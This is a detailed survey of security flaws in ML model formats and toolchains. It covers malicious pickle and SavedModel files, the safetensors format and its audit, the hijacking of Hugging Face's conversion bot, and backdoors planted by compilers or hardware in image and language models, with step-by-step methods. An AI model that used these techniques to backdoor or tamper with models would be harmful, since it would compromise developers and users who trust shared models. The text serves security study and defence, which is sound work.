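The policy required users to run every untrusted model inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Anyone training across several machines had to isolate their network, because TensorFlow's internal server executed whatever it received. A company had to audit its models before putting a model server on the open internet. Even a file of weights could be dangerous, because a model can choose between two branches based on a stored value. A stranger who supplied only the weights might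 be able to select a harmful branch that somebody else had written.

There is a good case for this policy, because it describes the software accurately and a sandbox also limits the damage from undiscovered bugs. The developers considered permitting only a short list of safe operations but still recommended a sandbox. Van Rossum and Peters had made a similar argument about pickle in 2003, when they removed a check that nobody had audited.

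The main objection to the policy is that it leaves sandboxing to the people least able to do it. Someone who downloads an image classifier may not know how to build a sandbox, or that they need one. In the current version, TensorFlow's developers acknowledge that there are no good ways to detect malicious models. They also list the input formats they consider safe, including PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV and CSV, and tell users to sandbox the rest. JPEG is not on the list, so on a strict reading, any website that uses TensorFlow to classify visitors' JPEG photographs needs a sandbox.

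The policy of telling users that models are programs can also become a reason to leave fixable flaws alone. HiddenLayer (2024), a security firm, reported that TensorFlow Probability, an add-on for statistical models, passed part of a model file to pickle when it loaded a certain kind of layer. Google replied three days later that the risk did not meet its threshold for escalation and that HiddenLayer was welcome to publish. The policy is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a loader needs a hidden call to pickle. Keras already had a safe loading mode by 2024.

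### Files, networks and hidden branches in a graph

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a computation graph of named operations, and TensorFlow supplies the code for those operations. An attacker who writes a graph therefore can't add new code directly and can only use TensorFlow's existing operations. Some of these read and write files, because training programs need to load data and save their progress.

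*Malice in Chains*, a set of conference slides by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, demonstrated what an attacker could do with three of them. The first reads a file, so a model can return the contents of a private document as its "prediction". The second writes a file, so a model can replace a legitimate program on the disk with malicious code that runs when someone starts the program. The third lists the files in a directory, which helps an attacker find files worth reading or replacing.

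Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched for such operations systematically. They found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that remain part of a model when someone saves it. They then used a large language model to sort these by what they could do, which gave five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. They built four attacks from 20 of the functions: one leaked a file, one exposed the victim's IP address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of them. The study does not show that anyone was using the technique on real victims.

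Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, say the scanners fail because they look for names on a list of suspicious functions and often have no information about what other functions can do. Adding more names helps only up to a point. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, point out that harmless models need many of the same functions, and that the same function can be benign or malicious depending on its arguments. A dataset reader, for example, might open a folder of training images or a file of passwords. Zhu and colleagues proposed checking the arguments, such as file paths and network addresses. Ali and Case instead ran each model and recorded its requests to the operating system. Their tool caught all four attacks, but it can only catch behaviour that occurs during the test run.

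ONNX, the format for moving models between frameworks, gives an attacker fewer options. Janus and colleagues knew of no way to run code from an ONNX file, but the format was vulnerable to directory traversal. An ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and refer to them by path. If the loading program doesn't check the path, a malicious model can direct it to a file outside the model's folder.

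Both formats can also carry an architectural backdoor, an extra branch in the graph that stays inactive until the input contains a particular pattern and then overrides the model's answer. It doesn't give the attacker control of the computer, but it is hard to remove. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. The hidden branch still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights. In a separate test, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. A commercial scanner has flagged possible examples on Hugging Face, including SoccerTwos.onnx, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

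### The TensorFlow advisories of 2021 and 2022

TensorFlow's early list of security advisories has six for 2018, at least four of them from Tencent's Blade team, and two for 2019. Its later list has 34 for 2020, 200 for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023.

Fuzzing produced many of these reports. Researchers had begun to fuzz TensorFlow's operations one at a time, which got around the problem that Xiao and colleagues had described, since the fuzzer no longer had to reach an operation through a whole model. The fuzzer in *IvySyn* (2022), from Brown University, found a typical flaw in DeleteSessionTensor, an operation that deletes a stored tensor:

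1. The operation expects a handle, a single piece of text that identifies the tensor. In TensorFlow a single value is itself a tensor, with no dimensions.
2. A Python program can pass it a tensor of some other shape, such as an empty list.
3. The C++ code does not check the shape before it asks for the single value.
4. An internal assertion, which TensorFlow calls a CHECK, then fails and stops the entire process, including any other work it was doing.

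The fix is to check the shape at the start and return an error if it is wrong. Here the assertion at least stops the program before it accesses the wrong memory. Without an assertion, the C++ code may use a bad shape or number to calculate a memory address, and read or write outside the tensor.

*ConFL* (2023), a paper on another fuzzer, reports 84 TensorFlow vulnerabilities, all with CVE identifiers, and traces them to inputs with unexpected shapes, types or values. A zero could cause a division by zero, a very large number could overflow an integer, and a negative number could make the program read outside a buffer. The paper concludes that framework developers had put performance and functionality ahead of checking input, and that empty arrays were a particular weakness.

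The totals depended heavily on who was looking for vulnerabilities. According to the credits in TensorFlow's list, security teams at two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Baidu, reported the vulnerabilities in 176 of the 200 advisories for 2021. In 2022, TensorFlow's own developers found 39, and researchers at Brown University reported about as many.

PyTorch had far fewer CVEs than TensorFlow, though not necessarily fewer flaws. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) collected 278 records of past vulnerabilities for TensorFlow but found only four CVEs for PyTorch. It searched PyTorch's public bug reports instead and identified 98 that it classed as security vulnerabilities. Much of the difference came from how the two projects labelled their bugs.

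A count of 200 does not mean that attackers had 200 ways into a working system, because many of the flaws only crashed the program and an attacker needed some way to pass the bad value to the vulnerable operation. A visitor to a photo-classification site normally controls the picture but not the arguments of each operation inside the model. Someone who supplies the model does control them, but that person could already read and write files through TensorFlow's ordinary operations. Some entries were more serious, including two for code injection, one in 2021 and one in 2022, in a command-line tool for inspecting saved models.

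TensorFlow's developers have since narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. The 2019 policy covered any bug that made TensorFlow crash or access memory it did not own. Under the current policy, memory corruption in an operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless model of the kind used in production. The developers ask anyone reporting such a bug to demonstrate this on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. A crash caused by a hostile model no longer counts. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes later vulnerability totals impossible to compare with those of 2021 and 2022.

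By the end of 2022, outsiders had tested TensorFlow's individual operations quite heavily, but they had mostly looked for crashes. The functions that Zhu and colleagues abused were still in version 2.15.0, released after this wave of reports. A fuzzer would not have flagged them, because they were working as intended. To find that kind of problem, someone has to ask what a feature allows an attacker to do, as the auditors of individual ML libraries began to do more often from 2023.

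## Malicious model files and the first replacement format, 2021 to 2023

In March 2021, Trail of Bits warned about the safety of pickled models and released Fickling, a free tool for taking pickle files apart. The firm also urged PyTorch's maintainers to switch to a safer format, but they left users to deal with the risk. In September 2022, as hobbyists were sharing image generators, Hugging Face started work on safetensors, a format that cannot run code.

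### Reading a pickle without running it

Python's pickletools module can list a pickle's opcodes without running them, but someone then has to work out by hand what hundreds of stack operations do together. Fickling automates this with Trail of Bits' own version of the pickle machine, which goes through the opcodes in order using a simulated stack and memo. It records imports and function calls without executing them. Because a called function never runs, its return value is unavailable, so Fickling puts a placeholder on the stack and continues. Programmers call this technique symbolic execution.

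Fickling then prints the whole file as a Python program. For the list with the hidden greeting, the first line of the program is `_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')` and the second builds the list. Symbolic execution is difficult for most software because each branch adds more paths to explore. A pickle has no branches or loops, so Fickling can record every call in the file in one pass, but it can't show what the called functions will do on a particular machine.

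Fickling also has a safety check that looks for likely malicious calls. It reports the call to eval as almost certain evidence of an attack. Even when it finds nothing wrong, it warns that the file may be unsafe and tells users not to load it if it came from an untrusted source. When Janus and colleagues ran the check on a tampered image classifier, it flagged the inserted code, but it also flagged the ordinary PyTorch functions that rebuild tensors as "inherently unsafe". This caution is justified, but someone who sees that warning on every normal model will probably learn to ignore it.

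The same tool could insert code into a pickle. To show this, Trail of Bits altered a model from PyTorch's official tutorial so that loading it listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. That directory would often contain a company's other models and its source code. The firm also worried about cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure ML, which ran models their customers uploaded. If a service did not separate its customers properly, one customer's model might be able to read another's.

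### "Check where it came from"

Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub on 25 January 2021. Two days later, the maintainers replied that they would consider adding more warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a third party's model was trustworthy and came from its stated source.

Trail of Bits thought this was inadequate, for two reasons. Attackers were already publishing malicious software packages under names that differed from popular ones by a letter or so, and they could do the same with models. An attacker could also tamper with a legitimate model's weights file without changing its source code. A user might then read all the code in the repository, find nothing wrong, and still run the attacker's program when loading the weights.

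Users also had few tools for checking a file's origin. Trail of Bits knew of no model format that included a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. TensorFlow could check the files it downloaded, but the option was off by default and relied on a checksum in the filename, which an attacker could rewrite. A reliable checksum would have helped against tampering, but not against a malicious publisher.

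A safer weights format would not have protected PyTorch Hub's users from hostile Python code. But many people wanted only the weights, and a format that could not encode function calls would have removed the danger for them.

### Image generators on home computers

In August 2022 Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on a home computer's graphics card. The weights came as a .ckpt file, a PyTorch checkpoint and therefore a pickle. People soon retrained the model to draw in particular styles, or blended several versions, and posted the results as new .ckpt files.

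Many of the people who downloaded these files weren't programmers. They saved a file in a folder and chose it from a menu in a program such as AUTOMATIC1111's web interface. Checking a file's source could mean little more than looking at the nickname of whoever posted it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a joint announcement with Hugging Face and Stability AI, gives the example of a malicious model that steals its user's bitcoins. Nobody seems to have counted how many hobbyists loaded a malicious checkpoint, so the case for a new format rested on how easy the attack was.

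Hugging Face first tried stopgaps. Its *Pickle Scanning* advises users to download from people they trust, rely on signed changes, or convert weights from TensorFlow or JAX, another Google framework. The hub also began to display the functions that each pickle imports. This helps users who know which names to expect in a PyTorch file, but most people choosing models there would not have known them.

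The same page mentions an experiment with a new format. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the safetensors repository to 22 September 2022. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the format was created because the risk of running malicious code, acceptable when the field was young, would become unacceptable as open sharing became central to it. The timing also suggests a possible link to Stable Diffusion, which had come out a month earlier, and image tools did become prominent users of the format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists AUTOMATIC1111's interface, ComfyUI, InvokeAI and the model-sharing site CivitAI among the projects that use it.

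### How a safetensors file works

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* explains why existing formats fell short, in a comparison it calls "very personal and probably biased". NumPy's .npy format already stored arrays as a short header and raw bytes, but NumPy's formats did not support bfloat16, a 16-bit number type common in machine learning, and a small malicious .npz archive could expand to fill the computer's memory. Protocol Buffers limited a file to two gigabytes. HDF5 seemed a good fit, but its library had about 210,000 lines of code and a history of memory-safety flaws, while safetensors had about 400 lines.

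A safetensors file has three parts:

- The first eight bytes give the length of the header, N, as an unsigned whole number with the least significant byte first.
- The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON. For each tensor it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and two offsets, BEGIN and END, which locate the tensor's data. Offsets count from the start of the data, so the first tensor begins at 0. An optional entry called `__metadata__` can hold notes, but only as text.
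- The rest of the file is the data, with the numbers in each tensor stored row by row.

Suppose a model has a single tensor named "w", with two rows and three columns, containing the numbers 0 to 5. In the float32 type each number takes four bytes, so the data takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header comes to 57 characters, and the library adds spaces to bring it up to a multiple of eight, so that the data starts at a position the processor can read efficiently. The file is laid out like this, counting bytes from 0:

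| Bytes | Contents | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–7 | 64, then seven zeros | Length of the header |
| 8–64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}` | Description of the tensor |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72–83 | 0.0, 1.0, 2.0 | First row |
| 84–95 | 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | Second row |

The whole file is 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes. To find the number in row i and column j, also counting from 0, a program goes to byte 72 + 4(3i + j). The last number, in row 1 and column 2, starts at byte 92. The file contains no function names and no instructions to call a function.

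A loader still has to distrust the header, because an attacker may have written it. The code of Hugging Face's own loader, docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, makes these checks before it gives out any data:

1. The file has at least eight bytes, and the header length is no more than 100 million. Without a limit, an attacker could tie up the program with an enormous header.
2. The header fits inside the file.
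3. The header is valid text and valid JSON, with the expected fields.
4. The first tensor begins at offset 0 and each later one begins exactly where the previous one ended, so there are no gaps or overlaps. If tensors could overlap, a small file might describe thousands of large tensors that all used the same bytes, and fill the computer's memory when a program copied them out.
5. The size of each tensor matches its description. For a tensor with dimensions d₁, …, dₖ and b bits per number, END − BEGIN must equal d₁ × … × dₖ × b / 8. The loader rejects the file if the multiplication gives a number too large for the computer to store.
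6. The last tensor ends at the end of the file. In the example, 8 + 64 + 24 must equal 96, so one extra byte is enough for the loader to refuse the file.

The documentation also requires the header to start with an opening brace. The loader's developers wrote a check for this but left it switched off, so the loader accepts a header that starts with a space, which a stricter program would reject. This is probably harmless, but it shows that two programs can differ in which files they accept even when the format is very simple.

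Safetensors could also load models faster, which gave developers who had never worried about pickle a reason to switch. The file's header lists where each tensor is stored, so a program can read only the ones it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

### What the format leaves out

Safetensors does not store the model's architecture. The Transformers library supplies the code for common architectures, but the code for a new one usually has to come from the model's author. A user who agrees to run a stranger's code is about as exposed as before safetensors.

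A training checkpoint is also hard to move to safetensors because it may contain Python objects that aren't tensors. A researcher can store the tensors in safetensors and the rest in a separate file, but must then write code to reassemble the checkpoint.

The loader does not check the values of the weights, which can include infinities or the special value "not a number". Either can ruin a calculation. The weights can also contain hidden data. Janus and colleagues calculated that the largest layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has room for 2.4 megabytes in the eight least significant bits of its weights, with no visible loss of accuracy. That is enough for malware, but something else has to extract and run it. A pickle can carry both the hidden data and the instructions that unpack it.

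### The audit of March 2023

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, engaged Trail of Bits to review the library, in a joint effort with Hugging Face and Stability AI. In their week-long review of the Rust library and its Python interface, Dahlgren and colleagues rated three of their ten findings as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and left one undetermined. Hugging Face had responded to all ten by 26 April:

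| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loader does not compare offsets with the size of the data | Medium | Made the loader reject extra data |
| Size calculations can overflow | Medium | Added overflow checks |
| The loader accepts tensors with no elements | Informational | Made a fix, then withdrew it |
| Code for reading part of a tensor does not check the requested range | Low | Added the check |
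| The library has too few tests of hostile input | Medium | Added tests and checks |
| Saving a file can crash if the metadata does not convert to JSON | Informational | Made the library handle the error |
| JSON is ambiguous, so programs may disagree about a file | Low | Improved the documentation |
| The tool that converts PyTorch files can run arbitrary code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation prompt |
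| Most Python dependencies have no fixed version | Low | Specified versions |
| The library does not check for infinities and similar values | Informational | Documented the behaviour |

The first finding meant an attacker could make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. At the time, safetensors loaders read from the front and ignored anything after the last tensor. Many programs that read ZIP archives tolerate unrelated data before the archive, and the newer Keras model format is a ZIP archive. An attacker could therefore attach a Keras model to the end of a safetensors file, and different programs would load different models from it. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* explains that a harmless model could pass a hub's checks while the user's program loaded a backdoored one. To demonstrate the technique, the reviewers published their report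 as a file that was both a PDF and a ZIP archive, with four example polyglots inside.

The overflow could make a huge tensor look small. Computers commonly use 64-bit numbers for sizes, and these wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A tensor with dimensions 2 and 2⁶³ + 3 should have 2⁶⁴ + 6 elements, but the calculation gives 6. The loader would then have accepted 24 bytes as the right amount of float32 data.

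Mistakes like these often let attackers read or corrupt memory in C++ programs. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which stops a program when it tries to read beyond the end of a buffer, so the likely result was a crash. The reviewers rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic and data handling "weak". Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47748* describes a flaw in a later C++ program without Rust's protection. The program, stable-diffusion.cpp, runs image models and has its own code for reading .ckpt files. That code did not check for the end of a pickle as it read, so a truncated file could make it read other memory, and a fuzzer produced crashes in under a second.

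Hugging Face was credited with resolving nine of the ten findings. The exception concerned empty tensors, which the loader had to accept because PyTorch produces them. For three of the nine, the response was a change to the documentation or a warning. The current documentation forbids repeated names in the header but includes the caveat "Not all parsers may respect this". Hugging Face kept JSON, although the reviewers had recommended eventually replacing it with a binary header. They had also wanted a version number and a fixed signature added at the start of the file before the format became more widely used, but it still has neither.

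EleutherAI announced that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This was true of the library and the file format, but the conversion tool in the same repository loaded PyTorch files with unrestricted pickle. The reviewers described how an attacker might use the tool to run code on Hugging Face's hub. They gave no severity rating because they didn't know whether the hub used the tool or how well protected it would be. For the long term, they recommended turning on PyTorch's weights-only option, which restricts what a pickle can call, or removing the tool.

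### The attack on the conversion service

Hugging Face ran a public web service, based on the same conversion script, to help people move to safetensors. A user entered a repository's name, and the service loaded its PyTorch weights, saved them in the new format, and used an official account called SFconvertbot to propose adding the new file to the repository. Anyone could request this for any public repository, including someone else's.

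In early 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported that the service loaded models in the same unsafe way the audit had described. After the audit, a warning with a confirmation prompt had been added for people running the script from the command line. The web service ran the conversion without it, and no one would have been there to read the prompt anyway.

HiddenLayer submitted a model containing hidden code that ran as soon as the conversion service loaded the model. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files to catch failed conversions, but by then the hidden code was already running inside the converter and could disable the comparison. HiddenLayer also confirmed that the converter could contact an outside server. The converter had access to the token that let the service act as SFconvertbot, so an attacker could have copied the token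 and proposed changes to any repository on the hub under the official bot's name.

HiddenLayer did not take the token. It used its own imitation of the service to test whether an attacker could stay in the service and alter models that other people converted later. A change made during one visit remained after the page reloaded. The real service was built similarly, so the same attack would probably have worked there, and could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

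The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and repositories belonging to Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer examined a Google model with about 3.8 million downloads in a month and found no sign that anyone had tampered with it. These figures show how much people trusted the bot, but they are not evidence that an attacker ever exploited it.

An owner who still had the original model file could check one of the bot's proposals by loading both the original and converted files and comparing their weights, which a correct conversion leaves unchanged. Checking the weights by eye would not work because they are long lists of numbers. The owner would also need to know that the comparison was worth doing, and the proposal looked like a routine security improvement from Hugging Face.

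Hugging Face ran the converter in a container, which separated it from the company's other systems, but the valuable token was inside the container too. A safer design would open the pickle in a throwaway environment with no network access or tokens, check the resulting safetensors file, and pass it to a separate program that could propose the change.

### Attacks that change the model

The researchers who attacked the converter wanted access to its environment. In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described a different approach, called Sleepy Pickle, in which code inside the file alters the model as it loads. The firm had already warned in 2021 that a pickle could change a model according to the time of day or the name of the computer.

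Sleepy Pickle was an attack meant for well-defended machines. Code in a pickle may run in a sandbox, behind a firewall, with nothing worth stealing within reach. But the model still has to receive users' questions and return answers, so an attacker who controls the model can reach those users without breaking out of the sandbox. TensorFlow's advice to run untrusted models in a sandbox would not have helped much.

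The code can change the weights, or it can replace the Python functions that handle the model's input and output. Trail of Bits demonstrated three attacks:

- In a copy of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, a small change to the weights made the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact while leaving its other knowledge intact. The addition made the file less than 0.1% larger, and the code checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
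- A modified function recorded private text that people gave to the model. When the attacker submitted a document containing a secret word, the model included the stolen text in its reply.
- In a program that summarised web pages, a modified function added malicious links to the summaries.

All of this happens in memory after the file has loaded, so comparing the weights on disk with the original will show no difference. Any pickle that the same program loads can alter a model already in memory, so the malicious pickle doesn't need to contain the model.

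The attack normally ends if the user retrains the model and saves it to a new file, because the new pickle won't contain the attacker's code. Part 2 of *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a way around this, called Sticky Pickle. As the file loads, the malicious code stores a copy of itself in the model and changes Python's function for saving pickles. That function then adds the copy to each new file it makes from the model, so later versions also contain the malicious code.

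Safetensors would stop the attacks that depend on running code, including the stolen text, the malicious links and the copying, but someone could still publish a model that already contained the false claim about bleach. That version would be easier to investigate, because everyone would receive the same weights and the change could not depend on the user's time zone. Converting a compromised model to safetensors might not clean it. If the converter loaded a pickle that altered the weights in memory, it would save the altered weights as a valid safetensors file.

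## Compilers and GPU programming languages, 2022 to 2026

A safetensors file cannot run code when loaded, but the model inside often goes through an ML compiler before use. In 2022 researchers showed that a malicious compiler could add a backdoor during compilation, and in 2025 another group showed that an ordinary compiler could activate a backdoor already hidden in the weights. The compiled GPU kernels have a more familiar weakness, because most languages for writing them rely on the programmer to keep memory accesses in bounds.

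### From model to machine code

In eager execution, a framework such as PyTorch runs a model one operation at a time, launching a ready-made GPU kernel for each. This wastes time because every launch adds overhead and every intermediate result must be written to memory and read back. An ML compiler analyzes the whole model in advance so it can combine and rearrange operations.

It does this through intermediate representations (IRs), which are versions of the program somewhere between the model's description and machine code. Apache TVM, a popular open-source compiler, uses three levels:

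- The graph IR lists the model's operations and shows which results feed into which. At this level the compiler makes changes that suit any hardware, such as fusing two neighbouring operations into one.
- The operator IR is closer to machine code, with explicit memory allocation and parallelism.
- The backend IR is the language of a particular target, such as CUDA for NVIDIA's GPUs. Other tools then produce the machine code.

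*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of fusion in which a model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. TVM works out the constants in advance and produces code for 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, and the second takes one multiplication and one addition.

Few people read a compiler's output. Developers usually check a model's accuracy and safety in the framework, before compiling it for deployment. The output is also hard to read. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code, on a compiled copy of the language model BERT. The result ran to tens of thousands of lines, and 114 of its functions had only generic names.

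### ImpNet, a backdoor from the compiler

Clifford's group altered TVM so that it added a backdoor to every model it compiled. They changed one Python function, which inserted a trigger detector into the graph IR just before TVM converted it to operator IR. The detector examines each input and produces a value t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. In effect, the compiled model then returns

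y = t × (attacker's answer) + (1 − t) × (model's answer)

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In one demonstration, a violent threat got past a classifier for harmful content because the word "and" appeared at the right intervals. Seven uses of "and", with gaps of up to nine tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), allow 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. A search of Wikipedia found no text that matched the demonstration's pattern. For images, the trigger was a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with its colour values changed by a single step, too little for a person to see. Each of the patch's 300 colour values carries one binary digit, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for anyone to try.

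The compiler adds this backdoor after the training data and weights are final, so neither contains any sign of it. Retraining doesn't help if the developer then uses the same compiler. Childress and colleagues class ImpNet as an architectural backdoor, like the hidden branches that other attackers put in ONNX files. Anyone can inspect the graph in an ONNX file, but TVM can compile the whole model into a single machine-code library. Clifford and colleagues chose that mode because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct.

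In tests by Clifford's group, the ImpNet backdoor worked every time and did not affect accuracy on normal inputs. This reliability is less surprising than it would be for a backdoor in the weights, which a model has to learn from examples, because ImpNet is ordinary program logic that checks for an exact pattern. Since the match must be exact, JPEG compression or a little random noise could destroy the trigger, but the group expected that an attacker could design a more robust one.

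In the compiled BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, including calls to three extra functions that tested for the trigger. The researchers judged that an analyst could find the backdoor with precise knowledge of the attack, but not in general. Ken Thompson made the same point about ordinary software in 1984. He described a C compiler that inserted a backdoor into the login program and into new copies of itself, even though the source code of both programs was clean.

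### Why the order of addition matters

A non-malicious compiler also changes a model's results slightly, because of rounding. A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million) it can represent only multiples of 8. It can store 100,000,000, for example, but not 100,000,001.

To compute (1e8 + 1) − 1e8, where 1e8 means 100,000,000, the computer adds 1, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 8, which is 1e8 again, and subtracts 1e8 to get 0. If it subtracts first, as in (1e8 − 1e8) + 1, it gets exactly 0 and then adds 1 to get 1.

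Multiplying matrices means adding up long lists of products, and compilers and chips add them in whichever order runs fastest. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) took a matrix of 10,000 entries, all equal to 0.01, and summed their squares. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. The results differ because NVIDIA's software uses a different multiplication kernel on each chip.

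Engineers normally ignore differences this small. To check whether this was justified, Chen and colleagues first ran three image classifiers on 100 test images each, before and after compilation. The outputs were never identical, but they differed by less than a millionth, and the predicted label never changed. The researchers call such a compilation "observable decision equivalent", meaning that it gave the same decisions on every input tested, which does not guarantee the same decisions on other inputs.

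### Activating a backdoor with an unmodified compiler

Chen's group then built models that behaved normally until somebody compiled them. The attacker only trains and publishes the model, and the victim uses the official compiler. The method has four steps:

1. Split the model in two at its first activation layer. A typical activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and lets positive ones through.
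2. Design a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image, that pushes values in the first part higher than any clean image does.
3. Run triggered images through the original and compiled versions of the first part, and set the activation layer's threshold between the two sets of values.
4. Train the second part of the model to give the attacker's label when a value gets past the threshold, and the correct label otherwise.

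Suppose a triggered image produces 0.500001 before compilation and 0.500003 after. With the threshold at 0.500002, the activation function turns the first value into zero and the second into 0.000001. The later layers then only have to learn to distinguish zero from nonzero values.

They tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it succeeded at least 99.88% of the time in every setting for five of the six models, but the rate for the sixth fell to 96.64%, so the 100% reported in the abstract is slightly too high. On clean images, the compiled and original models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a victim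 would have no clean copy for comparison.

Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. The detectors examined the models before compilation, when the trigger had no effect. The result shows that scanning the uncompiled model is not enough, but leaves open whether the detectors would miss the backdoor in the compiled version.

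The attack can also target a specific combination of compiler and hardware. One model responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time after PyTorch compiled it for a GPU, but only at chance level with five other combinations. A victim who tested the model with TVM and then deployed it with PyTorch's compiler would have seen nothing wrong during testing.

### Popular models with no planted backdoor

The same study looked for errors caused by compilers in the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face in January 2025. For each model, Chen's group adjusted 100 ordinary images until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compiling the model changed the label it gave. Where it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values for as long as compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a "natural trigger"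 and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models, including a Microsoft classifier with more than 220 million downloads.

These findings are much less alarming than the planted backdoors. Nobody hid a backdoor in the 31 models, the triggers are large, and the prediction only changes between two labels that the model scored almost equally. An attacker who can edit that much of an image could probably fool the classifier with a conventional adversarial example, without needing to know which compiler the victim uses. The practical concern is reliability, because a developer who tests one version of a model and ships another can't assume that the two agree on borderline cases.

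### Hardware and language models

Two groups extended the idea in 2026. Möller and colleagues made image classifiers that classified a chosen image differently depending on which NVIDIA GPU ran them. They moved the model's decision boundary very close to that image, then reordered weights or flipped a few of their bits until two GPUs produced different results. This worked for nearly every pair of GPUs, but each backdoor covered only one to a few specific images, and the method failed when they tried to cover more.

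In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced a more general attack on seven language models with one to eight billion parameters. They found the layer where eager and optimised execution differed most consistently, edited some of its weights to magnify the difference, and trained the later layers to respond to it. The backdoor needed both a trigger phrase in the prompt and optimised execution. Its average success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler, 61.7% with a feature that replays recorded GPU work, and 95.4% when the victim rounded the weights to eight-bit numbers.

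Moving the attack from PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, cut the average to 55.3%. This figure is hard to interpret because every task had only two possible answers, so a model merely confused by the trigger would score about 50%. The results also ranged from strong transfer to almost none. Concealment was imperfect too, since roughly one triggered prompt in ten in the main tests lost its normal answer even in eager mode. *FloatDoor* (2026) describes a related attack on language models, in which training enlarges the rounding differences until the model can detect which platform it is running on, whatever the input.

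Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on clean data, was effective against most of these backdoors:

| Study | What activates the backdoor | Success rate | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clifford and colleagues | Malicious compiler, plus a trigger in the input | 100% | Unchanged if the same compiler is used |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary compilation, plus a trigger | 96.6% to 100% | 4.8% to 24.4% on three models, where chance is 1% to 10% |
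| Möller and colleagues | A particular GPU, for one chosen image | About 94% or more for nearly all pairs | 6% or less after one training step |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimised execution, plus a trigger | 62% to 95% on average, depending on the optimisation | 2% or less |

### What the attacks require

All of these attacks need a victim who accepts something from the attacker, and in most cases the attacker has easier options. An attacker who controls the compiler on a developer's machine can already run any code there, and could steal the model. Clifford's group concede that an attacker who distributes precompiled models could just as easily use another kind of backdoor. ImpNet is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to influence a model's users for a long time without being discovered.

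Getting malicious code into a compiler is still plausible. An attacker could offer a developer a compiler without its source code, run a compilation service, or contribute support for a new chip to an open-source project. The fake torchtriton package of December 2022 had already brought hostile code into test versions of PyTorch. Clifford's group thought reviewers could catch a malicious contribution by reading it line by line, but that automated checkers would probably miss it, because they look for errors such as buffer overflows and ImpNet contains none.

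The attack by Chen's group requires less, since anyone can publish a model, and it works in a safetensors file because the backdoor consists only of numbers. A publisher could plant a conventional backdoor with less effort, so the compiler-activated kind is worthwhile only against someone who scans a model before compiling it. It therefore mostly threatens careful organisations. None of these studies describes an attack on a real victim.

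The second objection is that people should test the compiled model, which would certainly help. After compilation, the Chen group's backdoor behaves much like a conventional one, and the same detectors gave clearly more suspicious scores to a conventionally backdoored model. Some detectors would need changes because they rely on gradients, which a compiled model often cannot supply. Comparing the model's predictions before and after compilation on ordinary test images would reveal almost nothing, since they match on nearly all of them.

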